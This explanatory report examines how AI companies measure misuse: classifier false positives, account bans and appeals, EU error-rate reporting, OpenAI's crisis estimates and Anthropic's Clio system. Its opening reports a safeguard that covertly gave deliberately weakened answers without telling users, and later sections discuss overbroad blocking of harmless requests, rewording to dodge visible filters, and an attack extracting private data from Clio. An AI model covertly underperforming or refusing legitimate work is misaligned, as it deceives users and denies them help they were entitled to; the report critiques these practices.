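The launch version of Fable 5 also had a safeguard that took effect without notifying users. It targeted requests for help in building frontier language models, such as work on the infrastructure for training them. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Fable would still answer these requests, but with deliberately reduced effectiveness. Anthropic disclosed this only in a paragraph of a 319-page safety document. It estimated that the safeguard would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic, a separate figure from the 5% of sessions. If "traffic" means requests, that is 300 in every million.

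Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company imposed the restriction because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without matching safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but that would not stop developers willing to break them. Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way, and the policy analyst Dean Ball called the restriction "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic would keep using its own best model for the same research.

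Anthropic reversed the decision on 10 June and apologised. It promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that API users would receive a reason for each refusal (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). It kept the restriction itself, which it now also defended on national security grounds, saying that it did not want Claude to help adversaries optimise their own AI chips.

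In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while. An attacker who sees a notice can reword the request until the notice stops appearing. But the notice also lets a harmless user report a mistake, and Anthropic uses these reports to tune the classifiers. A user who received a quietly weakened answer would probably have blamed the model and reported nothing, so Anthropic would have learned less about its error rate.

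### Suspension and return

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both new models, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had prompted Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It said the behaviour fell within the safety margin and was routine defensive work.

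Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Fable returned on 1 July. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not publish how many more. By its own account of the incident, users had more harmless requests flagged so that Fable would stop doing something other models would still do.

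### The August update

Biology changed in the other direction. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten its rules for what to block, adding detailed exemptions for harmless uses, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable could now do more to explain lab results and symptoms, teach biology and help clinicians. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, now to the newer Opus 5.

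The 85% figure is across Anthropic's products, and the effect on a particular customer depended on the product and the mix of questions. Claude's own apps and developer platform received the new classifier on 6 August, while customers using Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait. The new classifier would probably eliminate nearly all biology fallbacks in a homework app, but might eliminate few in a drug-design tool.

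An 85% drop in fallbacks does not mean 85% fewer errors. Imagine that the old classifier sent 1,000 biology requests to Opus, and compare two possible replacements:

| Requests that fall back | Old classifier | Replacement A | Replacement B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a weapon | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Legitimate dual-use research | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Everyday questions | 900 | 50 | 55 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |

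Both replacements cut fallbacks by 85% and wrong flags on everyday questions by about 94%. If the 90 legitimate researchers also count as errors, A cuts false positives by about 86% and B by about 85%. But B misses half of the weapons requests, while A misses none. There are so few of these requests that the difference barely affects total fallbacks.

Nor does the drop show that misuse fell, since the people in the example ask exactly the same questions before and after.

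To judge the update, an outsider would need the miss rates of the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests, including some that experts had disguised as ordinary research. Anthropic wrote that it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no number. To show a miss rate below about 1%, a classifier would have to catch all of about 300 independently chosen harmful requests. Even then, the result would hold only for the kinds of disguise the testers had thought of.

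*Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September launch post for the next version, describes the same improvement as an 85% drop in how often the biology safeguards fire on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. This figure covers only one kind of false positive, whereas the August figure covered all biology fallbacks. The two percentages would match if nearly all the fallbacks had been harmless questions of this kind, or if the other fallbacks had fallen by the same proportion.

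The September post is similarly ambiguous about cybersecurity. In one place it reports 60% fewer false positives, and in another about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Part of the reduction came from Anthropic changing its rules to let Fable search for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Some requests that were correctly blocked under the old rules are therefore now allowed. Users get fewer interruptions either way, but only a comparison under the same rules would show whether the classifier had become more accurate.

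### Accepting errors when a miss could be catastrophic

Anthropic defends its false positives on the grounds that a wrongly flagged student still gets an answer from Opus, while a missed request might help somebody build a biological weapon. The company judged that Fable 5 without safeguards could give such a person capabilities available nowhere else. It also expected sophisticated attackers to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, which makes a narrow classifier easier to evade. Legitimate research can look dangerous too. For example, to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure fall sharply.

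The evidence of danger was substantial but uncertain. In one exercise Anthropic reported, six teams with access to Mythos 5 designed a way to protect rice from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists outperformed all three teams that included specialists, which suggests the model can substitute for rare expertise. But there were only six teams, and the task was defensive. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

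According to Anthropic, the alternative to a very broad classifier was to delay the whole release by weeks or months. Biologists would have been using Opus during that delay anyway, so the broad classifier left biologists little worse off and gave everyone else Fable sooner. This argument for broad blocking weakens over time, because a narrower classifier becomes possible and each further month of broad blocking prevents research that could have gone ahead.

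An appeal to catastrophe alone can also justify blocking any number of harmless requests, if the imagined harm is large enough. To set a limit, Anthropic would have to estimate how much a block lowers the chance of an attack, given what Opus, rival models and published papers already offer. The June incident suggests that for some requests in the cybersecurity margin, the reduction was close to zero. For advanced biology, where Anthropic believes Fable can do what other sources cannot, the reduction could be much larger.

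### Verified access

Even a better classifier cannot distinguish a vaccine researcher from a poisoner who asks the same question, so Anthropic vets some users. Its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program give them models with looser safeguards in their own field. The life sciences program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, offers life scientists Mythos 5.1 with the other safeguards still in place.

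In terms of the precision formula, verification splits one population into two with different base rates. Suppose the detector from the first worked example, with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, screens a million dual-use biology requests, 100 of them malicious. Now suppose that verified researchers send 800,000 of the requests, including 8 of the malicious ones:

| Group | Requests | Malicious | Precision of flags |
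|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 1,000,000 | 100 | 8.3% |
| Verified | 800,000 | 8 | 0.9% |
| Unverified | 200,000 | 92 | 29% |

Among verified users, more than 99% of flags would be wrong, which is a good reason to loosen the classifier for them. Doing so would let through about 800 more harmless requests and up to seven more malicious ones. Among everyone else, the same detector would become more than three times as precise. This gain depends entirely on the vetting. If malicious users passed as easily as honest ones, both groups would have the original base rate and the split would achieve nothing. A stolen account or a dishonest employee would also be more dangerous in the verified group, where the safeguards are weaker.

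Verification intrudes on privacy in a way that a content classifier does not, because researchers have to tell Anthropic who they are and what work they do. The company can then connect sensitive questions to a named person or laboratory. Anthropic also uses less formal evidence for its Opus models. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "a range of account trust signals" that help reduce false positives, but does not list them. A user with a poor score would have no way to know why, or to correct it.

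The benefits also go first to people with institutional backing. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, so a student, an independent researcher or a scientist at a foreign university still faced the public classifier. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, reports that the company has since expanded both programmes. Fable 5.2 keeps strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Opus 5.5, which belongs to a separate line of models, now has biology classifiers similar to Fable's.

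## Anthropic's account bans and appeals

A fallback leaves a wrongly flagged user with a weaker answer, but a ban takes away the whole account. Every half-year, Anthropic publishes how many accounts it banned, how many banned users appealed and how many of those appeals succeeded. The totals run from 1.1 million bans in the second half of 2024, reported by Anthropic (2025), to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, reported by Anthropic (2026):

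| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Overturned as share of appeals | Overturned as share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

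Neither of the last two columns is Anthropic's rate of wrongful bans, though either could be mistaken for it. In the latest half-year, the two columns differ by a factor of almost 29.

### From overturned appeals to wrongful bans

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans, and about 11 million bans went uncontested. If all the uncontested bans were correct, Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 accounts, or 0.37% of those it banned. If uncontested bans were wrong as often as contested ones, the total was about 1.2 million, or 10.6%. For the previous half-year, the same two assumptions give 1,700 and about 47,000 wrongful bans.

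Both assumptions are probably wrong. People who broke no rule have the best reason to appeal, so mistakes should be more common among contested bans than among uncontested ones. Somebody who runs a thousand automated accounts will usually find it easier to open new ones than to contest each ban. But many wrongly banned people don't appeal either. Someone who had used a free account twice may just switch to another chatbot.

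Reviewers make mistakes too. They may reject an honest appeal or restore an account that did break the rules. If every overturned ban really was a mistake, then:

wrongful bans = overturned bans / (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)

Anthropic publishes only the number of overturned bans. Different guesses for the other two quantities give very different results for the first half of 2026:

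| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 105,000 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 80% | 525,000 | 4.6% |
| 5% | 50% | 1.68 million | 14.7% |

The last row is above 10.6%, so even the overturn rate among appeals is not an upper limit.

Anthropic does not say whether the appeals in one half-year concern bans from the same half-year, which adds to the uncertainty. A user banned in late June may appeal in July, and an appeal filed in June may still be undecided when the period ends. If a quarter of the 398,000 appeals were still open at the end of June, about 14% of the decided ones had succeeded.

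The share of disputed decisions that are overturned can be far from the share of all decisions that are wrong. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that rules on social media disputes, overturned the platforms in more than three-quarters of its decisions up to August 2025, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. In some of those cases, it ruled for the user only because the platform had not sent the disputed content. The figure also covers only disputed decisions, so it does not show that platforms get three-quarters of all their decisions wrong.

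A random sample of bans would give a much better estimate of the share of bans that are mistaken. If reviewers re-examined 1,000 randomly chosen bans and found 50 mistakes, the true rate would probably be between about 4% and 6.5%, regardless of who had appealed. This would take far less work than handling 398,000 appeals, but the reviewers would need more evidence than the original decisions were based on, or they might repeat the same mistakes.

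### An eightfold rise

Between the last two half-years, bans and appeals each rose almost eightfold, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. If appeals had succeeded at the earlier rate, Anthropic would have restored about 13,000 accounts instead of 42,000. The success rate may have risen because Anthropic's detectors became less accurate, because its reviewers became more willing to reverse bans, or because more bans rested on grounds that users can easily disprove, such as being in an unsupported country.

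Part of the rise in bans must come from growth in the number of users, but Anthropic does not publish its total number of accounts alongside its ban figures. Its quarterly revenue grew more than eightfold between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). The number of users may have grown much more slowly. Sacra, a research firm, puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier.

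A change in the rules could also raise the count. Anthropic (2025) described bans in the first half of 2025 as a response to breaches of its Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude. For the next half-year, Anthropic (2026) added breaches of its terms of service and of its Supported Region Policy, which limits the countries where people may use Claude. If the count began to include bans for these breaches at the same time, that may explain some of the increase from 690,000 to 1.45 million. It cannot explain the later jump to 11.4 million, because the description was the same for the last two half-years.

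Stricter enforcement of existing rules could explain more. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* presents its regional limits as a way to keep AI from "authoritarian adversaries". A company that gets better at detecting users' locations can ban many more people without changing its rules. A student in an unsupported country who uses Claude for homework would then lose their account. The ban would be correct under Anthropic's rules, but the student has not misused the model in the sense of trying to harm anyone.

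A few organisations can also account for thousands of bans. Miller (2026) reported in *Anthropic Identifies Illicit Campaigns Targeting Its AI Models* that Anthropic had accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using over 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's capabilities. Even if Anthropic banned all of them in the first half of 2026, they made up only 0.2% of its bans in that period. Mass-created accounts could explain the rise only if there were far more of them than in this case.

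There were about 3.5 appeals for every 100 of the ten million additional bans, almost the same rate as before. If those bans had fallen on automated accounts that never appeal, the number of appeals would have stayed near 52,000. This suggests that either many of the additional accounts belonged to ordinary people, or the operators of fake accounts also appeal in bulk.

Misuse may also have increased. In September 2026 Anthropic released a report on activity that its investigators had disrupted since December 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the cases included cyberattacks, state surveillance, influence campaigns, scams and work on conventional weapons. These cases show that serious misuse occurs, but not whether it became more common, because investigators chose them for being notable.

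Anthropic combines all these kinds of ban in one total, so a rise in the total doesn't show whether misuse bans rose. The published totals would be the same if Anthropic had banned 500,000 accounts for misuse in each of the last two half-years and bans for other reasons had risen from 950,000 to 10.9 million. Anthropic already divides its child-safety reports by how it detected the material, so a breakdown of bans by reason seems feasible.

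### Revenue from customers who broke the rules

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company needs before it can sell shares to the public. In it, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules had brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. Revenue for that period was $33.2 billion, so the estimate comes to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) explains that Anthropic earned this money before it restricted or closed the accounts, and that the filing does not name the customers.

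A share of revenue cannot be converted into a share of users, because customers spend very different amounts. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers, each worth at least $100,000 a year, provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue, while about 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. The average large customer therefore brought in about $2.2 million a year, and the average small one about $230. The rule-breakers' revenue could have come from roughly 750 to 1,050 average large customers, or from 7 to 10 million average small ones. Banned free accounts don't affect the estimate because they bring in no revenue.

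The estimate includes breaches of Anthropic's commercial terms, so, like the ban total, it mixes misuse with other violations. It covers only customers Anthropic has identified, so better monitoring could raise the figure even if customers' behavior did not change. Anthropic warned that the estimate may change as it uncovers past activity. The estimate also does not show how many of these customers Anthropic identified by mistake.

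The filing indicates that enforcement can reduce Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic expects the share of revenue from rule-breaking accounts to shrink and warned that this could slow its growth, though the timing and size of any effect are uncertain. It therefore has a financial reason to investigate carefully before it bans a large customer. It has no such reason with a free account, because closing one saves computing power and loses no sales.

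Anthropic expanded its systems for finding violations and restricting accounts in August and September 2026, after the half-year with 11.4 million bans. The expansion therefore cannot explain that total, but it may well increase the next one. According to the filing, some banned customers may also return through replacement accounts. The number of bans can therefore exceed the number of people banned.

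### Bulk bans and wrongly banned users

In early 2026 Anthropic banned an average of 63,000 accounts a day. If each review took five minutes, checking every account before banning it would have taken about 950,000 hours, the work of more than 900 full-time employees over the half-year. Reviewing only the appeals at the same speed would have taken about 32 employees. Banning in bulk and correcting mistakes on appeal takes far less staff time, but it relies on wrongly banned users to point out the errors.

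Speed is another reason to ban in bulk. The three developers in Miller's report had over 16 million exchanges with Claude, and Anthropic connected their accounts partly through internet addresses and other technical data. If employees had read each account's conversations before closing it, the remaining accounts could have kept operating in the meantime. Anthropic also faces pressure from governments. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarises the filing's warnings that outsiders have got around Anthropic's access controls and that failing to keep out foreign state actors could bring regulatory action. The filing also describes a September 2025 operation in which Chinese state-backed hackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a few.

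These arguments are strong for networks of fake accounts but weaker for isolated accounts, where there is no network to stop and a wrong decision is more likely to hurt a real customer. When accounts are grouped by technical similarities, an honest user who shares an internet address with a banned network may also look like part of it. One badly designed rule could therefore ban thousands of people before the first appeal arrives.

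Banned users complain that they have to argue against a decision without seeing the evidence for it. No AI Lockout, a campaign against such lockouts, lists Anthropic's totals alongside other companies' figures in *Public Data. Public Sources* and notes where they are not comparable. A programmer or student who wins an appeal has still gone without the account in the meantime, and Anthropic's half-yearly figures don't include how long appeals take.

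OpenAI's published procedures leave users with similar uncertainty. *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) states that the company "may" tell a user the reasons for a decision, and that misusing the complaints process can lead to action. The warning is aimed at abuse such as plainly unfounded notices, but it could also discourage honest users who are unsure what the company thinks happened. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no totals for bans or appeals, so it can't be used for comparison with Anthropic's figures.

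### The European duty to report error rates

The European Union requires companies to publish some of the information missing from these totals. Its Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online services that took full effect in February 2024, covers parts of both Claude and ChatGPT. Under Article 15, all but small companies must report each year on their automated moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error".

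Since July 2025 companies have had to use a standard template for these reports. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires separate rows for the accuracy, precision and recall of each type of moderation system, such as each classifier. Companies must also separate suspended accounts from terminated ones, and count the decisions that software made alone. For complaints, they must report how many decisions they upheld or reversed and the median time they took to do so. The template has categories for inauthentic accounts, age limits and geographical requirements, the kind of breakdown that Anthropic's ban total lacks.

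Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is the least useful of the three measures when misuse is rare. The detector in the first worked example had a precision of only 8.3%, but its accuracy was 99.9% because it correctly did not flag almost ten million harmless conversations. A detector that never flagged anything would have a slightly higher accuracy, 99.99%. A company cannot calculate recall from the content it removed, because recall also depends on how much misuse its classifier missed. To estimate that, the company has to check a sample of the content it did not remove.

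Companies may also mean different things by accuracy. TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, when it removed about 27.8 million items. If that means 99.2% of removals were correct, TikTok wrongly removed about 220,000 items. If it covers all moderation decisions, the number of wrongful removals could be much higher or lower.

Anthropic's DSA report covers May to December 2025. Its written overview describes the classifiers but gives no error rates, and refers readers to the completed template for the data. The data cover only the Claude.ai features that fall under the DSA, so even a full set of error rates would not apply to all 1.45 million accounts Anthropic banned in the second half of that year. Anthropic also says that the template's format does not always suit a service like Claude.ai, and that it supplied data where applicable and reasonably practicable.

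OpenAI's report for 2024, which predates the template, has a section headed "Indicators of accuracy and possible rate of error" that contains no error rate. It says the violations behind an account termination typically come from manual review, although an automated system records each account's violations and sends warnings. The only performance figure is a 42% improvement for a new moderation model, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Without the starting value, this could mean a rise from 0.5 to 0.71 or from 0.7 to 0.99. The figure also doesn't show how often the model was wrong at the threshold OpenAI used.

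OpenAI used the template for 2025 and explained its method in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. The letter says that human oversight supplements the automated systems, but like Anthropic's overview, it doesn't include the figures, which are in the spreadsheets. It also explains that OpenAI records warnings as suspensions of service, so some "suspended" users may not have lost any access. If OpenAI removes an item and also closes the account, it counts two actions, so the total number of actions is larger than the number of items.

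The companies produce all of these figures themselves. For ChatGPT, outside checks will begin in January 2027. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that OpenAI will have to undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The new duties clearly apply to ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, but it is unsettled how far they extend to ordinary chats, which make up most of what a misuse detector screens.

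Anthropic calculated that Claude's EU audience was well below the 45 million threshold in the six months to October 2025, so the DSA does not require the company to commission such audits. Its next annual report, covering the year in which bans rose eightfold, is due by the end of February 2027.

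## OpenAI's estimate of users in crisis

Anthropic's ban totals count its own decisions, whereas the figures OpenAI published in October 2025 estimate how many people show signs of a mental health crisis while using ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people. Headlines such as ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* followed.

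Counting ChatGPT users in distress poses the same problem as counting misuse, though distress is not misuse, because real cases are rare and the detector makes mistakes.

### What OpenAI counted

The estimate appeared in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI defined the signs of three kinds of distress, asked outside mental health experts to review the definitions, and estimated how often the signs appear in real use:

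| Signs of | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* gave the same head counts. Adding them up would count some people twice, because one user can show signs of several kinds of crisis. The weekly number of users with at least one kind is between 1.2 million and 3 million. The yearly total for suicidal planning could range from 1.2 million, if the same people showed signs every week, to over 60 million, if they were different people each week.

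The two percentages for suicide also have different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Both are based on text, so they may include a user who is writing dialogue for a character and omit somebody in real danger who never mentions it to ChatGPT.

OpenAI called the figures initial estimates that could change significantly. It warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can greatly change the result. In a footnote, it compared its detector to a test for a rare disease, which may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI accepted some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, but it published no false-positive rate, recall or margin of error for these estimates.

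OpenAI reported that psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 of the model's replies agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If they found half of the replies desirable, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and the kappa would be only about 0.4 to 0.5. These ratings don't show whether clinicians would agree on which users are in crisis.

ABC7 News seems to have misread another number in the post when it reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help such as crisis lines 9% of the time. The figure probably comes from a test in which 91% of the new model's replies met OpenAI's standards. OpenAI had filled the test with conversations likely to produce bad replies, and said that the test's error rates do not represent ordinary use.

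There is little to compare the estimates with. Before 2025, OpenAI's investigators looked for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations but did not yet search conversations for self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Later publications have concentrated on other measures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT's replies in a 2026 post on recognising risk that builds up over several conversations. Its first report on teenage users, from October 2026, gave figures for time spent, such as an average of less than 15 minutes a day, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters story.

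A new percentage might not be comparable with the old one. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that a classifier had underestimated how serious some content was, and that the company was adjusting its thresholds. If OpenAI made the detector behind its estimates more sensitive in the same way, the reported share of users in crisis would rise even if the users had not changed.

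### Correcting for the detector's errors

Epidemiologists have a standard way to handle this problem. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and explained how to adjust it. The observed rate is the sum of true and false positives:

observed rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

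Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Suppose that a detector with a recall of 90% flags 0.15% of users. The error rates in this table are illustrations, not OpenAI's:

| False-positive rate | True rate | People, at 800 million users | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.11% | about 890,000 | 67% |
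| 0.10% | 0.06% | about 440,000 | 33% |
| 0.15% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the false-positive rate rises by one user in 1,000, the estimate therefore falls from 890,000 people to zero. Even the lowest rate in the table is hard to achieve, because it applies to everything a person writes in a week.

The true number could also be higher than 1.2 million, because detectors miss some people. If the detector had a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the true rate would be 0.20%, or 1.6 million people.

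False flags also make changes over time look smaller. If the true rate in the middle row doubled, the observed rate would rise by only a third, from 0.15% to 0.20%, because the number of false flags would stay about the same.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it, and the Bristol Vaccine Centre's guide to its software for this calculation notes that exact rates are very hard to get. The formula also gives an impossible negative rate if the observed rate is below the false-positive rate. In the example, a false-positive rate of 0.20% would give a true rate of −0.06%. This usually means that the detector has a lower false-positive rate among real users than it had in testing.

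### Labelling a random sample

A company can measure its detector's error rates by having trained people label a random sample of users' conversations, including those of users it did not flag, because recall depends on the cases the detector missed.

A simple random sample has to be very large to measure such a low rate accurately. If the true rate is 0.11%, a sample of 11,000 users will contain about 12 real cases. Finding 12 cases would be consistent with any true rate from about 0.06% to 0.19%. To estimate the rate to within a tenth of its true value, reviewers would have to label about 350,000 users.

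Sampling flagged and unflagged users separately takes much less work. In the first row of the table, the detector flags 1,500 of every million users. If reviewers label 1,000 of the flagged users and find 670 real cases, there are about 1,000 real cases among the 1,500. If they also label 10,000 unflagged users and find none, the detector is unlikely to be missing more than 3 cases per 10,000 unflagged users, or about 300 per million. That puts the true rate between about 0.10% and 0.13%, a far narrower range than 11,000 labels from a random sample of all users would give.

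For rarer problems, even this method needs a huge sample. If 1 user in 10,000 misuses a model, an upper limit of 3 missed cases in 10,000 is three times the base rate, so reviewers learn almost nothing about recall from it. To lower the limit to a tenth of the base rate, they would have to label 300,000 unflagged users and find no misuse.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly saw a crisis in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary users, a simple random sample would give an estimate of 0.21% instead of 0.11%. A second expert could remove many of these errors by checking every apparent case, and this would take little extra work because there are few cases. The loss of privacy is harder to reduce, since reviewers would be reading the conversations of thousands of people who had given no cause for suspicion. Removing names helps, but people often identify themselves in what they write.

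### Measuring a rate and picking out a person

A detector can be good enough to measure a rate even when most of the users it flags are false positives. In the middle row of the table, two-thirds of the flagged users are not in crisis. A researcher who knows the false-positive rate can subtract the estimated number of false positives from the total, but can't tell which users they are. If the company contacts a flagged user's family or the police, it may therefore do so about someone who is not in crisis.

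OpenAI does act on individual cases involving teenagers. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which can alert parents to dangerous conversations. The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media tested these alerts for its Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alerts arrived. OpenAI replied that linking can take hours to work, so most of the tests may have ended before the alerts were active. According to 凤凰网科技, Common Sense Media said that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations ever triggered an alert.

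If the alerts were active, twelve misses in a row would suggest that they catch at most about a fifth of such conversations on new accounts. The test could not measure how often parents receive false alerts, because all the testers raised dangerous subjects. Measuring that would require checking alerts sent to ordinary families, or having testers discuss harmless subjects such as a sad novel or a biology assignment.

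### How Clio groups conversations

A company that only wants to know what people use its model for doesn't need to identify anyone. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this purpose, and *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works.

Clio starts with a sample of conversations. A Claude model reads each one and summarizes it by answering set questions, such as what the user wants done, leaving out private details. A nurse's request for help with a résumé might become "improve a résumé for a healthcare job". Another model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard algorithm, k-means, then uses the embeddings to group the summaries into clusters.

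According to Anthropic, Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, so that unusual topics don't expose the people who raised them. For each remaining cluster, Claude reads a sample of the summaries and writes a title and a short description. Claude then checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals private information. Clio groups the rest under broader headings, which analysts can browse on a map. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

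To test Clio's accuracy, researchers generated about 19,000 artificial conversations on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic. Its accuracy was lower, at 84%, on a similar set about harmful subjects, partly because Claude was evasive when writing the test conversations.

### Finding false flags and misses

Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes by its misuse classifiers. Claude rated how concerning each of 500,000 randomly chosen conversations was, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, so the researchers could look for errors in the clusters where they disagreed.

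Clusters with many flags but low ratings pointed to false positives. The classifiers often flagged requests for help with résumés, possibly because the personal details made them look like attempts to track somebody. They also flagged harmless programming questions about security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Clusters with high ratings but few flags pointed to misses. The classifiers often overlooked translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules forbid, and flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

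This comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct. When people rated 200 conversations of the same kind, their rankings had a correlation of 0.84 with Claude's. But Anthropic's tools had flagged half of those conversations, so the match may be weaker on ordinary traffic. The comparison also doesn't give an overall false-positive rate or recall. It finds errors that recur often enough to form a cluster, such as those on résumés, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

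Clio is better at finding misuse coordinated across many accounts. In one case, it grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them. Authorised staff review suspicious clusters, and Anthropic does not automatically ban anyone based on a cluster alone.

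Anthropic uses weaker privacy protections in these safety investigations than in its research. For the investigations, Clio keeps small clusters, skips the final privacy check and lets a few authorised employees trace results back to individual accounts. Anthropic needs that link to ban the spammers, but it means a tool that can hide users' identities can also reveal them.

### Privacy tests

In a test of the research version, Claude checked each stage for private information and found some in about 10% of 5,000 original conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the final cluster descriptions.

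The privacy checker used in this test also makes mistakes, and was right 98% of the time on deliberately difficult examples. If it wrongly marked even 1.5% of harmless summaries as private, the middle figure could be all false positives. Missed details are a bigger concern for the final figure of zero, because a Claude model also wrote the descriptions and may overlook the same details as the checker.

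Outside researchers have shown that Clio's privacy protections can fail. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered medical details from up to 65% of the artificial target chats. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and described possible defences, but questioned how practical the attack would be. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that those defences will be enough without a mathematical guarantee of privacy, which a comparable system called Urania provides. The usual such guarantee, differential privacy, limits how much any one person's data can change the published result, so it also limits what the result can reveal about a single rare case of misuse.

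### From Clio to Anthropic Insights

OpenAI has since described a related system in which AI judges examine millions of conversations for misbehaviour by the model. The judges quote evidence from individual conversations instead of reporting only on groups.

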